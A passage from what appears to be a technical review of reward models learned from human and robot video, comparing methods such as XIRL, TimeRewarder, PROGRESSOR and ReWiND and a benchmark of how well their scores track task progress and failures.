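where κ is a scale factor based on how far the videos' first frames are from g. In the example above, the final embeddings are 2 and 2.1, so g = 2.05. Dividing by 4, roughly the average squared distance of the two first frames, gives the first video's frames rewards of −1.05, −0.28 and almost 0. Because the formula squares the distance, the first half of the task raises the reward nearly three times as much as the second half. The agent gets strong guidance at the beginning and weaker guidance near the end, where many manipulation tasks need the most precision.

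The reward is never positive and the agent receives it at every step, so the best strategy is to reach the goal quickly and stay there. The agent does not have to match the demonstrator's timing. Some earlier methods compared the robot with the demonstrator at the same time step, which penalises a robot just for moving more slowly.

### Four bodies sweeping blocks

Zakka and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulation, X-MAGICAL, to test whether the reward works for a body that was not in the encoder's training videos. The agent has to push three blocks into a coloured zone. It can be a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep all three blocks at once and needs 48 steps on average. The medium stick needs 60, the short stick needs 82, and the gripper, which often moves one block at a time, needs 111.

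The dataset has 1,000 demonstrations for each body. To make them, the team trained a policy for each body on the simulator's true reward and discarded failed attempts. XIRL learns from these videos without labels, but the team needed a labelled measure of success to produce and filter them.

In each of four tests, the researchers trained the encoder on three bodies and then used its reward to train a policy for the fourth. They also tried several other rewards:

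- The goal classifier outputs the probability that an image is the last frame of a demonstration.
- TCN, a time-contrastive network, gives nearby frames of the same video similar embeddings and distant frames different ones.
- LIFS matches frames from different bodies on the assumption that all bodies work at the same rate.
- The ImageNet reward measures distance with a network that has learned to classify photographs and has had no training on the demonstrations.

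Agents with held-out bodies learned significantly better from XIRL's reward than from the other learned rewards. They also needed no more practice than with the simulator's own reward, and sometimes less. This is plausible because the simulator's reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone, which stays the same until another block arrives, while XIRL's reward can rise as the agent approaches a block.

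The results are good evidence that comparing videos with each other teaches the encoder something the other training methods don't. TCN was trained on the same videos and, in this test, used the same distance-to-goal formula, so only the embeddings differed. The experimental conditions are favorable to the method in other ways. The background never changes, every demonstration ends with the same three blocks in the same zone, and the policy receives the blocks' exact positions instead of having to find them in an image.

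UDIL, a method that imitates demonstrators through task-relevant embeddings, has outperformed XIRL on XIRL's own benchmark. *Learn what matters* (2022) reran XIRL's published code and compared the two methods on the gripper and the long stick, the two most different bodies. UDIL did better in every pairing tested, including those with demonstrations from only one other body.

### From human video to a robot arm

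Zakka and colleagues also trained the encoder on real videos of people pushing an object and used the resulting reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. The arm learned with less practice than with the simulator's sparse reward alone or with RLV, an earlier method that requires people to pair human frames with robot frames. The comparison with RLV is weak because the RLV results come from the original RLV paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

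It is also unclear how much of the success came from the video. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, describe XIRL as using the environment's reward as additional supervision, and they left that reward out of their own experiments. If the puck experiment used that reward, the human videos sped up learning but didn't have to define the task by themselves.

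For a more varied test, the XIRL team filmed 93 videos of people moving five pens into one cup and then into another. The demonstrators used tools including bare hands, ski gloves, tweezers, kitchen tongs and the claws of a lobster costume, and average times ranged from 11 to 38 seconds. In the published examples, an attempt that left the pens in the first cup ended with about half the reward of a complete one. An attempt that dropped the pens beside the second cup also scored low. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a handful of attempts, all by demonstrators rather than by a policy trained to maximize the reward. The team did not train a policy on this reward, nor did it train one on a real robot for any task.

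Kumar and colleagues came closer by training policies in simulation, using rewards learned from human videos with varied objects and settings, and then running the policies on a real xArm robot. Their own method, GraphIRL, keeps XIRL's temporal loss and its distance to an average final frame, but first reduces each image to boxes around the objects and the distances between them. The encoder therefore receives no information about colour or texture. The table gives percentage success rates over 15 trials per task.

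| Task on the real robot | XIRL | GraphIRL | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube to a target | 27 | 60 | 47 |
| Reaching a target | 26 | 86 | 93 |
| Putting a peg in a box | 6 | 53 | 60 |

Fifteen trials are too few to tell whether GraphIRL or the handwritten reward is better, but XIRL did much worse in all three tasks. XIRL also did worse in simulation, where it succeeded at reaching 48% of the time and GraphIRL succeeded every time, so the move to a real robot doesn't explain the gap. The two methods share a loss and a reward formula, so the likely cause is XIRL's image encoder. When the robot's scene looked different from the human videos, XIRL gave low rewards even to successful attempts, because their embeddings lay far from the average goal embedding.

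The same weakness appeared in X-MAGICAL when Kumar and colleagues trained the reward on the original graphics and then varied the environment's appearance. The long stick's success rate was 56% with XIRL and 99% with GraphIRL. XIRL thus handles a new body in a familiar scene much better than it handles a new scene. In-the-wild video combines a new body with a new scene.

Averaging the final frames is also risky when a task can end in more than one way. Suppose half the demonstrators put a cup on the left side of a shelf, with a final embedding of 0, and half put it on the right, with an embedding of 4. The average is 2, so the highest reward goes to images unlike the end of any demonstration, perhaps with the cup in the middle or still in the gripper. This problem can't arise in X-MAGICAL because it has only one goal zone. The reward also has no cut-off for success, so someone still has to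 decide how close to g counts as success.

### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL relies even more heavily on the assumption that every video ends in success. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They made clumsy demonstrations in X-MAGICAL by mixing random actions into the behaviour of trained policies, then balanced the data so that attempts moving zero, one, two and three blocks into the zone were equally common. They trained the encoder on 200 videos from each of three bodies and kept the medium stick as the new, unseen body.

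With 200 successful videos per body, XIRL's policy consistently pushed all three blocks into the zone and outperformed a policy trained on the true reward. With the mixed videos, the policy couldn't get any block close to the zone. A bad goal embedding can't explain this failure, because the researchers computed g from images known to show the completed task.

The temporal loss caused the damage because it matches every frame with a counterpart in another video, and the last frame of a failed attempt most naturally matches the last frame of a successful one. The encoder therefore learns to place both near the goal. In one failed attempt that Mattson and colleagues plotted, XIRL's reward rose sharply at the end although the task was not complete. The loss cannot mark a video as a failure, so adding unlabeled failures corrupts the measure of progress.

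The researchers then tried three ways of adding human judgement. The first ignores the temporal loss and learns a reward from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts. If R_i is the sum of the rewards over attempt i, the model predicts that a person prefers i to j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

and training makes the actual preferences as likely as possible. The second method, XIRL-Buckets, sorts the 600 attempts into 18 groups by quality and applies the temporal loss only within a group, so it never matches a complete failure with a complete success. The third, XTriplets, uses attempts ranked in threes. It trains the encoder to place the best two close together and the worst further away, then uses XIRL's distance to the goal as the reward. The table shows how often each reward ranked two medium-stick attempts correctly and how well the resulting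 policy did.

| Reward | Training videos | Added information | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy for the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Successes only | None | 84% | Consistently moves all three blocks |
| XIRL | Mixed | Correct goal images | 75% | Moves no block close to the zone |
| Goal classifier | Mixed | Correct goal images | 76% | Poor |
| Preference model | Mixed | 5,000 comparisons | 85% | Good, but behind XIRL with successes only |
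| XIRL-Buckets | Mixed | 600 ratings and correct goal images | 71% | Slightly behind the preference model |
| XTriplets | Mixed | Rankings of three attempts and correct goal images | 67% | Poor |

The comparisons and the ratings both recovered most of the performance, while XTriplets did about as badly as the goal classifier despite using far more labels. The ratings seem the most efficient option, since they came close to the preference model with about an eighth as many labels. However, a program produced all the labels from the simulator's true reward. People would make mistakes and would find it hard to sort videos consistently into 18 levels of quality. A rating also takes more thought than a choice between two videos, so the difference in effort is smaller than the difference in label counts.

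The ranking scores were a poor guide to which reward to use. XIRL-Buckets ranked fewer pairs correctly than XIRL did with mixed data, but trained a far better policy. Ranking accuracy weights every pair of recorded attempts equally, so a few false positives barely lower it, even though they can ruin a policy.

The preference model ranked pairs most accurately, but its policy tended to push as many blocks as it could in one sweep, and the reward gave it little incentive to go back for the rest. XIRL trained on successful demonstrations rewarded the agent even as it moved away from the zone to collect another block. When all the demonstrations succeed, the order of frames seems to capture useful detail about intermediate steps that comparisons of whole attempts miss.

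### Repeated and reordered stages

XIRL's remaining assumption is that all the videos pass through the same stages in the same order. The X-MAGICAL results show that the match needn't be perfect. A long stick that sweeps all the blocks at once may never produce an image with one block in the zone and two far outside it, but XIRL still worked across the four bodies.

Repetition is harder to handle. If a video shows a drawer opening and closing again, frames 10 and 30 might look identical, and an encoder that sees one image at a time must give them the same embedding. A trip that starts from either frame and finds a perfect match then returns half its weight to each, so its average position is frame 20 and the loss is 100. The encoder can lower this loss only by using a difference between the two images that is unrelated to the task, such as a moving shadow.

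*BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) uses a newer version of temporal cycle consistency that addresses this. It keeps several candidate matches for each frame instead of averaging them into one, gives less weight to frames without a counterpart, and compares several consecutive frames at a time. In one task, a robot repeats a four-stage cycle six or seven times per video, while people do the same about twice as fast. The matched frames belonged to the same stage 69% of the time when the human videos came from the robot's own setting, and 58% of the time when they came from other places. With a general-purpose image network, the figures were 39% and 42%. Liu and Song didn't test the original loss, so these results don't show how much the extra candidates helped. They use the matches to train policies, not as a reward, and acknowledge that the method may work less well when people and robots use very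 different strategies or do things in a different order.

Even with better matching, XIRL's reward wouldn't depend on the order of events, because it scores each image separately. In the pen task, a robot that skipped the first cup and put the pens straight into the second would finish with a full score. It would probably earn more in total than a robot that followed the instructions, because it would reach the goal sooner. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) proposes a reward called ORCA for such tasks. ORCA estimates the probability that the robot has passed through the situations shown in all the earlier frames of the demonstration, in order, and is now in the situation shown in the final frame. The robot doesn't have to match the demonstrator's pace, but ORCA needs a reference video, which XIRL was designed to avoid.

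## Does elapsed time measure progress on a task?

XIRL learns about progress by matching moments across videos. Many later methods use elapsed time instead. If someone opens a drawer in a 100-frame video, frame 60 gets a higher score than frame 30 because it is closer to the end. This labels every frame of every successful video without human annotation, and the robot gets a reward at every step instead of only when it finishes.

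A network trained on labels based on elapsed time may learn to follow the time itself, or the usual movements of the arm, and ignore whether the drawer is opening. All of these advance together in a clean demonstration, so the network can't learn from the labels which one matters. They stop advancing together when a robot fumbles, pauses or undoes its own work. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven even without mistakes. It jumps suddenly when the robot completes a subgoal and plateaus for long stretches while the robot searches or aligns something.

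### Why the clock can work

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for using time to measure progress. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. If the demonstrator wastes no steps, then at frame t of a T-frame video, the lowest possible remaining penalty is T − t, the number of frames left. A robot that always moved to a state with fewer frames left would therefore take the shortest route to the goal. The argument requires an optimal demonstrator, actions with predictable results, and images that show everything relevant to the task.

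Their method, TimeRewarder, trains a network to look at two frames, u and v, of the same video and predict the signed distance between them:

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a 101-frame video, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is 0.30, and from frame 50 to frame 20 it is −0.30. The reversed pairs are negative examples that need no extra data, much like LOReL's swapped images. Training samples short gaps more often, with a gap of one frame ten times as likely as a gap of ten, because the robot will need scores for consecutive images. During practice, the reward for each step is the predicted distance between the images before and after it. If the predictions were exact, the positive and negative rewards for pushing a drawer back and forth would cancel.

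Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated tabletop manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with 100 demonstration videos per task. After 200,000 steps of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten. TimeRewarder also beat the simulator's handwritten step-by-step reward on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because the handwritten rewards give little guidance before the gripper touches anything. The reversed pairs mattered most in tasks where the robot often failed to grasp an object. Without them, the network treated failed grasps as partial successes, and performance dropped sharply.

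These results are impressive, but the conditions suited the method. A script produced the demonstrations, so they contained none of the hesitation found in human video. The robot also received a separate signal whenever it completed the task, so elapsed time only had to guide it there, not define success. Liu and colleagues also ran the tasks without this signal and reported that no attempts succeeded, but it is unclear whether they meant every method or only an added baseline.

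They also tried human video on three tasks. Success rates were low with twenty human videos alone or one robot demonstration alone, but much higher with both. With 100 robot demonstrations, adding the human videos made little difference.

### A time-based reward that learns from practice

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, give their network three images: the start of the attempt, the present moment and the goal. If these are frames i, j and g of a successful video, the network learns to predict

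δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

If the start is frame 100 and the goal is frame 300, progress at frame 150 is 0.25. Because the goal image specifies the task, one network can handle many tasks. The network outputs a bell curve instead of a single number, and the reward is the centre of the curve minus a penalty for its width, so uncertain estimates give a lower reward.

Ayalew and colleagues adapt the network to a beginner's attempts by continuing to train it while the robot practises, using a procedure they call push-back. For images from the robot's own attempts, the training target is 0.9 times the network's current estimate. If the estimate is 0.60, the target is 0.54, and if the network learns this, the next target is about 0.49. The network also continues to train on the expert videos, which prevents the scores of images that look like an expert's from falling. The scores of images that only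 the robot produces do fall.

Push-back needs no labels, but it also lowers the scores of the robot's successful attempts. Performance on a simple reaching task peaked after about a tenth of the training and then declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that had become as good as the expert's. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses the same progress ratio with a different correction, which pushes the estimates for the robot's attempts towards zero with high uncertainty.

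PROGRESSOR's simulated experiments test time-based rewards more strictly than TimeRewarder's main results, because the robot received no success signal. On six Meta-World tasks, PROGRESSOR outperformed five other methods in most cases. Without push-back, it still beat all five at reaching and opening a drawer, but it did much worse on harder tasks such as hammering and opening a door. Time labels from successful videos were apparently enough for easy tasks, while harder ones also needed training on the robot's own behaviour.

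For a test on a real robot arm, Ayalew and colleagues trained the PROGRESSOR reward on more than a million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of kitchen videos from head-mounted cameras. They used it to weight robot demonstrations for imitation learning. Half of the 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks were failures, such as missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres. Policies trained with PROGRESSOR's weights succeeded more often on average than policies trained with equal weights or with weights from three other learned rewards.

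It's unclear how much of that gain came from better progress estimates. A frame with reward r has weight exp(0.1r), so a frame at full progress counts only about 11% more than one at zero. The rewards PROGRESSOR was compared with may also have had different scales, which would have changed the frames' weights. The estimates themselves are more informative than the gain. In the block-pushing task, PROGRESSOR's scores for successful and failed attempts separated clearly around the moment the robot went wrong, although the network had trained only on human video.

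### Pauses and missed handles

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson argue that elapsed time is a poor measure of progress in videos of ordinary people, because people hesitate, get distracted and do two things at once. Suppose one person grips a microwave handle at frame 30 and has the door open by frame 60. Another also grips the handle at frame 30, but then chats for 60 frames and has the door open by frame 120. The grip is labeled 0.5 for progress in the first video and 0.25 in the second. During the conversation, the label in the second video rises from 0.25 to 0.75 even though the microwave doesn't change. A network trained on many videos may average out some of this noise, but less of it if people tend to pause at the same point.

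Verghese and Atkeson also object that human video contains so few failures that a network may reward a robot for making the right movements without achieving anything.

Their alternative rewards the movement of the object. They first select human videos of the task and use existing vision models to find the relevant object and track points on it. A network then learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. When the robot makes an attempt, the researchers compare the predicted movement p of each point on the object with its actual movement q:

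score = max( (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), 0 )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. If the network predicts that a point on the door will move left, a movement to the left scores 1, one 60 degrees off scores 0.5, and one to the right scores 0. The reward combines the scores of all tracked points. A long pause in a human video can distort the predictions for that moment, but it doesn't change the targets for all earlier frames.

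Verghese and Atkeson compared their reward with VIP on a real robot arm. VIP is an earlier method that learns embeddings from human video, so that the distance between an image's embedding and the goal image's reflects the number of frames left. The arm started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations and then practised for 100 attempts, which took about an hour. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

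| Task | Before practice | After practice with the motion reward | After practice with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45.0 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| Folding a cloth | 45.0 | 73.3 | 8.3 |
| Wiping a counter | 40.0 | 56.7 | 21.7 |

Practising with VIP made the robot worse at every task. In one attempt, the robot missed the microwave handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, while the motion reward gave it none because the microwave hadn't moved. In one run of the cloth task, the robot learned to skip the grasp and hold its gripper over the opposite corner, where the gripper appears in the goal image.

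VIP's reward worked badly for this robot, but the time labels may not be to blame. Nair and colleagues saw the same failure, with the gripper parked where it appears in the goal image, when they used plain pixel distance, which doesn't depend on time. VIP was also a general model for many tasks, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task. Their comparison didn't include TimeRewarder or PROGRESSOR. Liu and colleagues had found a similar fault in VIP, whose score rose as a simulated robot mimed opening a window without touching the handle. TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot made contact. Liu and colleagues picked this single attempt as an illustration, but it suggests that some time-based rewards can distinguish real contact from miming.

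With the motion reward, the robot at first avoided finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt and it could collect more reward by continuing to move the object. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step to penalize delay. The method also still depends on elapsed time, because the motion network receives the fraction of the attempt that has elapsed as an input. A robot that works more slowly than the people in the videos may therefore get predictions for the wrong stage of the task.

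### A dropped cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In a clean 8-second demonstration, the gripper grasps the cup at 2 seconds, reaches the shelf at 6 and releases the cup at 8. The time labels for these moments are 0.25, 0.75 and 1, which seems a fair measure of progress. The robot's own attempt takes 16 seconds because it drops the cup halfway to the shelf. The table uses the clean demonstration as the scale for true progress.

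| Time | What has happened | True progress | Share of the attempt elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The cup is on the table | 0 | 0 |
| 2 s | The gripper holds the cup | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 s | The cup is halfway to the shelf | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 s | The cup has fallen back onto the table | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10 s | The gripper holds the cup again | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 14 s | The cup is at the shelf | 0.75 | 0.88 |
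| 16 s | The cup stands on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

If this recording entered the training data as a successful demonstration, the network would learn from its time labels that a cup lying on the table can mean the task is more than half done. Researchers can avoid this by training only on clean demonstrations. An ideal version of TimeRewarder would then give the robot 0.25 for the grasp, 0.25 for the first half of the carry and −0.50 for the drop, followed by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 as it recovers. These rewards add up to 1, the same total as for an attempt without a drop.

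A real network would do this only if its score depended on the cup. Just after the drop, the arm is still halfway to the shelf, so a network that had learned to follow the arm would keep the score near 0.50. Reversed pairs don't fully prevent this, because a demonstration played backwards shows the gripper carrying the cup back to the table, but never an empty gripper in mid-air with the cup below it. *ProgressFlip* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that reverse expert videos, and argues that they produce systematically high scores in unfamiliar situations.

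Verghese and Atkeson's reward would instead score the drop 0, because the cup is moving the wrong way, and add no penalty for the lost progress. The robot would then earn reward for the first half of the carry a second time. Subtracting 1 at every step should still leave it with less total reward than if it hadn't dropped the cup, since the attempt takes twice as long.

The cup example also shows a problem with a common test of reward models, which measures how closely their scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. At the seven moments in the table, true progress has a correlation of 0.82 with time, so a perfect reward model would score lower than one that only reported elapsed time. Liu and colleagues used such a test on unseen expert videos, and TimeRewarder scored higher than two other methods. The success rates of policies trained with TimeRewarder are much stronger evidence that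 its reward works.

### A benchmark where time and task come apart

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a November 2026 survey of 114 methods, includes a benchmark designed to separate task progress from the things that usually accompany it. The benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks under learned policies, so the robots made the mistakes in them. The videos show far fewer separate attempts, under 220 judging by the reported proportions, because up to three cameras filmed each attempt and some videos repeat an attempt with a narrower instruction.

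Annotators marked the moments when a robot completed part of the task, failed at it or undid it. A program converted these marks into a score for the state of the task, and the score falls when the robot loses progress. The benchmark groups attempts into four suites, each testing for a different way a score can be wrong.

| Suite | Example | What a reliable reward model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table but the stain remains | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
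| Broken constraint | The robot places an object in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Missing view | The camera can't see into the drawer | Indicate that the evidence is insufficient |

The study tested 27 evaluators, including 19 specialised reward models and seven general vision-language models. It did not test TimeRewarder, PROGRESSOR or the motion reward. The evaluator most similar to TimeRewarder was RynnValue, which learns from timestamps to predict how many seconds remain.

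The best models were good at judging finished attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Final scores were also useful for filtering attempts. When attempts were ranked by their final scores from Robometer, a reward model trained partly on comparisons between attempts, the top tenth were all full successes, compared with an expected 47% of a random tenth.

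Not every model could do this, and the models differed widely on the suites on motion without effect and broken constraints. These suites include 34 failed attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave only 6% of them a final score as high as that of a typical success, compared with 50% for VLAC-Cut, a model trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, and 72% for VLAC-8B.

Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The study checked whether each model's score moved in the same direction as the state of the task during every one-second interval in which that state rose or fell, about 17,400 in all. Only 9.8% of these changes were falls, so the table focuses on them. The table's ranking column uses Kendall's tau to compare the final scores with the true order of attempts at the same task. The two general models, in the last two rows, scored whole videos.

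| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time in successful attempts | Ranking of final outcomes | Falls detected (%) | Predicted falls that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | None predicted |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4 | 21 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26 | 18 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47 | 17 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.46 | 0.42 | 51 | 15 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27 | 28 |
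| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24 | 70 |

The general models missed about three quarters of the falls, but they were usually right when they did lower a score. Most of the specialised models had scores that fluctuated so much that few of the drops marked a real fall. When shown two consecutive images at a time instead of the whole video, all seven general models detected more falls but also raised more false alarms.

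RynnValue was trained on timestamps, yet its scores followed elapsed time less closely than those of any other learned model in the table. Its training shuffles frames and varies the gaps between them to discourage the network from simply counting time, which may have helped. But its scores didn't follow the task closely either, since about 85% of the falls it predicted weren't real. RoboReward learns from grades for whole episodes instead, yet its scores rose steadily with time and missed nearly every fall. Training on time labels is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's scores to track elapsed time.

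The survey concludes that scores during an attempt track elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. It examined 131 attempts in which the state fell at some point or ended short of completion. On most of them, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators correlated better with elapsed time than with the task state. The difference was small, with a median gap between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

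### Which mistakes the models noticed

When a robot dropped an object, vision-language models predicted a fall in progress far more often than they did in general. When it put something in the wrong place, they predicted one hardly more often than usual. According to the survey, this is because a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Robometer did somewhat better on wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of the resulting falls in progress. Time labels on a clean demonstration can't teach a model to tell a wrong placement from a correct one, because the correct placement always coincides with the end of the video.

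Losses of an earlier achievement were easier to detect. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, and one of the Robo-Dopamine models, which compare pairs of images, detected 68%. VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, although it had the best overall balance of detections and false alarms among the specialised models using one camera. These percentages come from 66 one-second changes in seven attempts, so the exact order could easily differ in a larger sample. In the bookshelf example, the scores from five of the nine models plotted dropped to almost zero when the shelf fell, while the scores from two ended higher than before.

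No evaluator indicated that the decisive view was missing. In 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven vision-language models reported progress in 55% to 99% of image pairs. These rates overstate the problem, because the prompt for image pairs required an answer of "closer" or "further" and offered no way to decline. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed almost flat, which is reasonable when the task isn't visible. The test therefore shows that the existing set-ups can't report missing evidence, but not that the models can't recognise it.

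Extra cameras helped when a model could take each view as a separate input. Four Robo-Dopamine models and SOLE-R1 did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with a good view alone. For a robot in a fixed workspace, adding a camera may be easier than training the reward model to indicate when its view is inadequate.

### Restarting the clock at each stage

Some recent methods still use time to measure progress, but they divide a long task into stages and measure within each one, so that a slow stage doesn't distort the labels for the rest. *Grana* (2026) describes how such labels can handle a real case like the dropped cup. A robot has completed six of nine subtasks when it loses the screw it was supposed to insert. It then picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. During these 19 seconds, the label stays at 6/9. It starts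 to rise only when the robot begins its recovery, and reaches 7/9 once the screw is in.

These labels still increase with time during useful work, but they stop increasing while the robot is doing the wrong thing. It is hard to know when they should stop. *Event2Reward* (2026) explicitly marks stalls and losses of progress, such as a fork that stays on the table through repeated grasp attempts, or a pot that falls behind the stove. At least some of its annotations are machine-generated and have not been checked by a person.

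Stages also add a source of error, since a model that misjudges the stage will misjudge everything within it. Two of the models in RRM-Bench-1K, ProcVLM and SOLE-R1, reason about the procedure in words before giving a score, but both still predicted a fall in progress in about a third of the intervals in which the robot was advancing.

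## Does a reward model need robot failures as well as human successes?

Human video contains few failures, and a robot in training fails in ways people seldom do, such as closing its gripper beside a handle and pulling back empty. Recordings of such attempts are scarce. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, blame the cost of robot time and the habit of filtering failures out of imitation learning datasets. They want the field to collect and publish recordings of failures. Other researchers think artificial failures, made by editing successful videos, can serve much of the same purpose.

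Failures matter because a reward model may score a failure as a success if its training data contained no failures of that kind. Suppose a success classifier for opening a drawer reduces each video to two numbers, one for the arm's movement, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a full reach and pull), and one for the drawer, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The movement has the larger scale because the arm fills more of the image. A successful video is (3, 1), and a video of some other task is (0, 0). The straight boundary that separates these two points by the widest margin gives the movement three times the weight of the drawer. If this classifier gives the successful video a 0.98 probability of success and the other task 0.02, it gives 0.96 to a video in which the arm makes the full movement but misses the handle, (3, 0). Adding one such video to the training data as a failure would move all the weight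 to the drawer.

Large reward models make similar mistakes. Tian and colleagues tested three of them on RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that human evaluators scored from 0 to 100. For simple picking and placing, the models' judgments of which of two attempts was better matched people's 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate recording, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards.

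Missing failures may not be the cause of the drop in accuracy, since tool use is also harder to see and judge. The researchers also added up each model's rewards over every frame of an attempt, which can give a long failure a higher total than a quick success. Testing whether missing failures are the cause requires changing the failures a model is trained on and keeping everything else the same.

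### Showing a model a few failures

Adapt2Reward, the 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, was an early attempt to add failures with little robot data. It starts from a model pretrained on human videos with text and adapts it using robot video of a few tasks in one environment, including failed attempts. The method groups failures that look alike into clusters. For each cluster, it learns a failure prompt, a set of numbers that is combined with the written instruction and changes its embedding. A video of a gripper missing the drawer can then match "close the drawer" combined with a failure prompt better than it matches the instruction alone. A modest amount of robot data can be enough because the model has already learned what most actions look like from the human videos. But the prompts can only represent kinds of failure that occurred in the robot data.

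Tian and colleagues tested the effect of failures more cleanly by changing only the model's prompt. They used GVL, which asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress in a video. Written descriptions of common failures hardly helped. Adding video of real failures raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On pouring and tool use, video alone was not enough, but agreement rose by about 10% when each failed example also included a reward for every frame.

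The researchers generated those frame-by-frame rewards with GVL instead of writing them by hand. They ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of rewards whose totals ranked the pair the same way the human evaluator had. They then used the worse attempt's rewards as the example.

The gains are modest. Because the examples showed failures at the same tasks as the test, the experiment supports collecting failures of the task at hand more than collecting failures in general. It also added no successful examples, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the scene rather than from seeing failures. It still makes sense for a laboratory with a fixed set of tasks to keep these failures, since the robot will produce them anyway and saving them takes little effort.

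Vision-language models have already seen many accidents in web video, but Tian and colleagues argue that such footage rarely shows a robot's mistakes or how people would score them. They also doubt that the errors come from a lack of touch and force sensors, since people can judge these attempts without such signals. That argument is weaker if the evaluators stood next to the robot and saw things its cameras missed.

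### Making failures out of successes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, much as LOReL swapped the first and last images. ReWiND plays a video of T frames up to a random frame i and then reverses it for k frames. The target for each frame up to i is its share of the video, t/T. For the t-th reversed frame, the target is

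(i − t) / T

With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the gripper closes around a cup at frame 6, the reversed frames show it opening and moving away, which looks like a failed grasp. The network also learns to output zero when a video doesn't match its instruction.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. The attempts came from policies at different stages of training. The rank correlation between ReWiND's rewards and the true order of the attempts was 0.82, and it fell to 0.56 without rewinding. Video-Language Critic, a reward model by Alakuijala and colleagues, scored −0.18 in the same test. It was originally trained on failures as well as successes, but here it had only the successful demonstrations.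 Rewound videos evidently resemble a learning policy's failures closely enough to be useful, at least in a simulator where the scenes look much alike.

On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person signalled each success and ended the attempt. A false positive from the reward model could therefore reward the wrong actions during an attempt, but it could not make the system record a failure as a success.

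ReWiND avoids collecting failures, but it needs successes from the robot's own workspace. In simulation, it used five demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks. Without them, the rank correlation fell to 0.18, even though the network was still trained on about 356,000 recordings from other robots.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, also get examples of lost progress from successful recordings. People mark where each step of the task ends, which gives every moment a progress value Φ between 0 and 1. The model then sees two moments, p and q, in either order. Its target is the fraction of the remaining task completed or the fraction of the earlier progress lost:

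H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (1 − Φ_p) if q comes later

H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / Φ_p if q comes earlier

If progress rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the robot has completed half of what remained, so H = 0.5. If progress then falls back to 0.2, the robot has lost two thirds of what it had achieved, so H = −0.67. Applying these changes in sequence always keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

After the model was adapted to a new task with a single demonstration, its reward helped a policy improve from near zero to 95% success in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. This is strong evidence that a reward model can guide learning on some real tasks without a large collection of failures.

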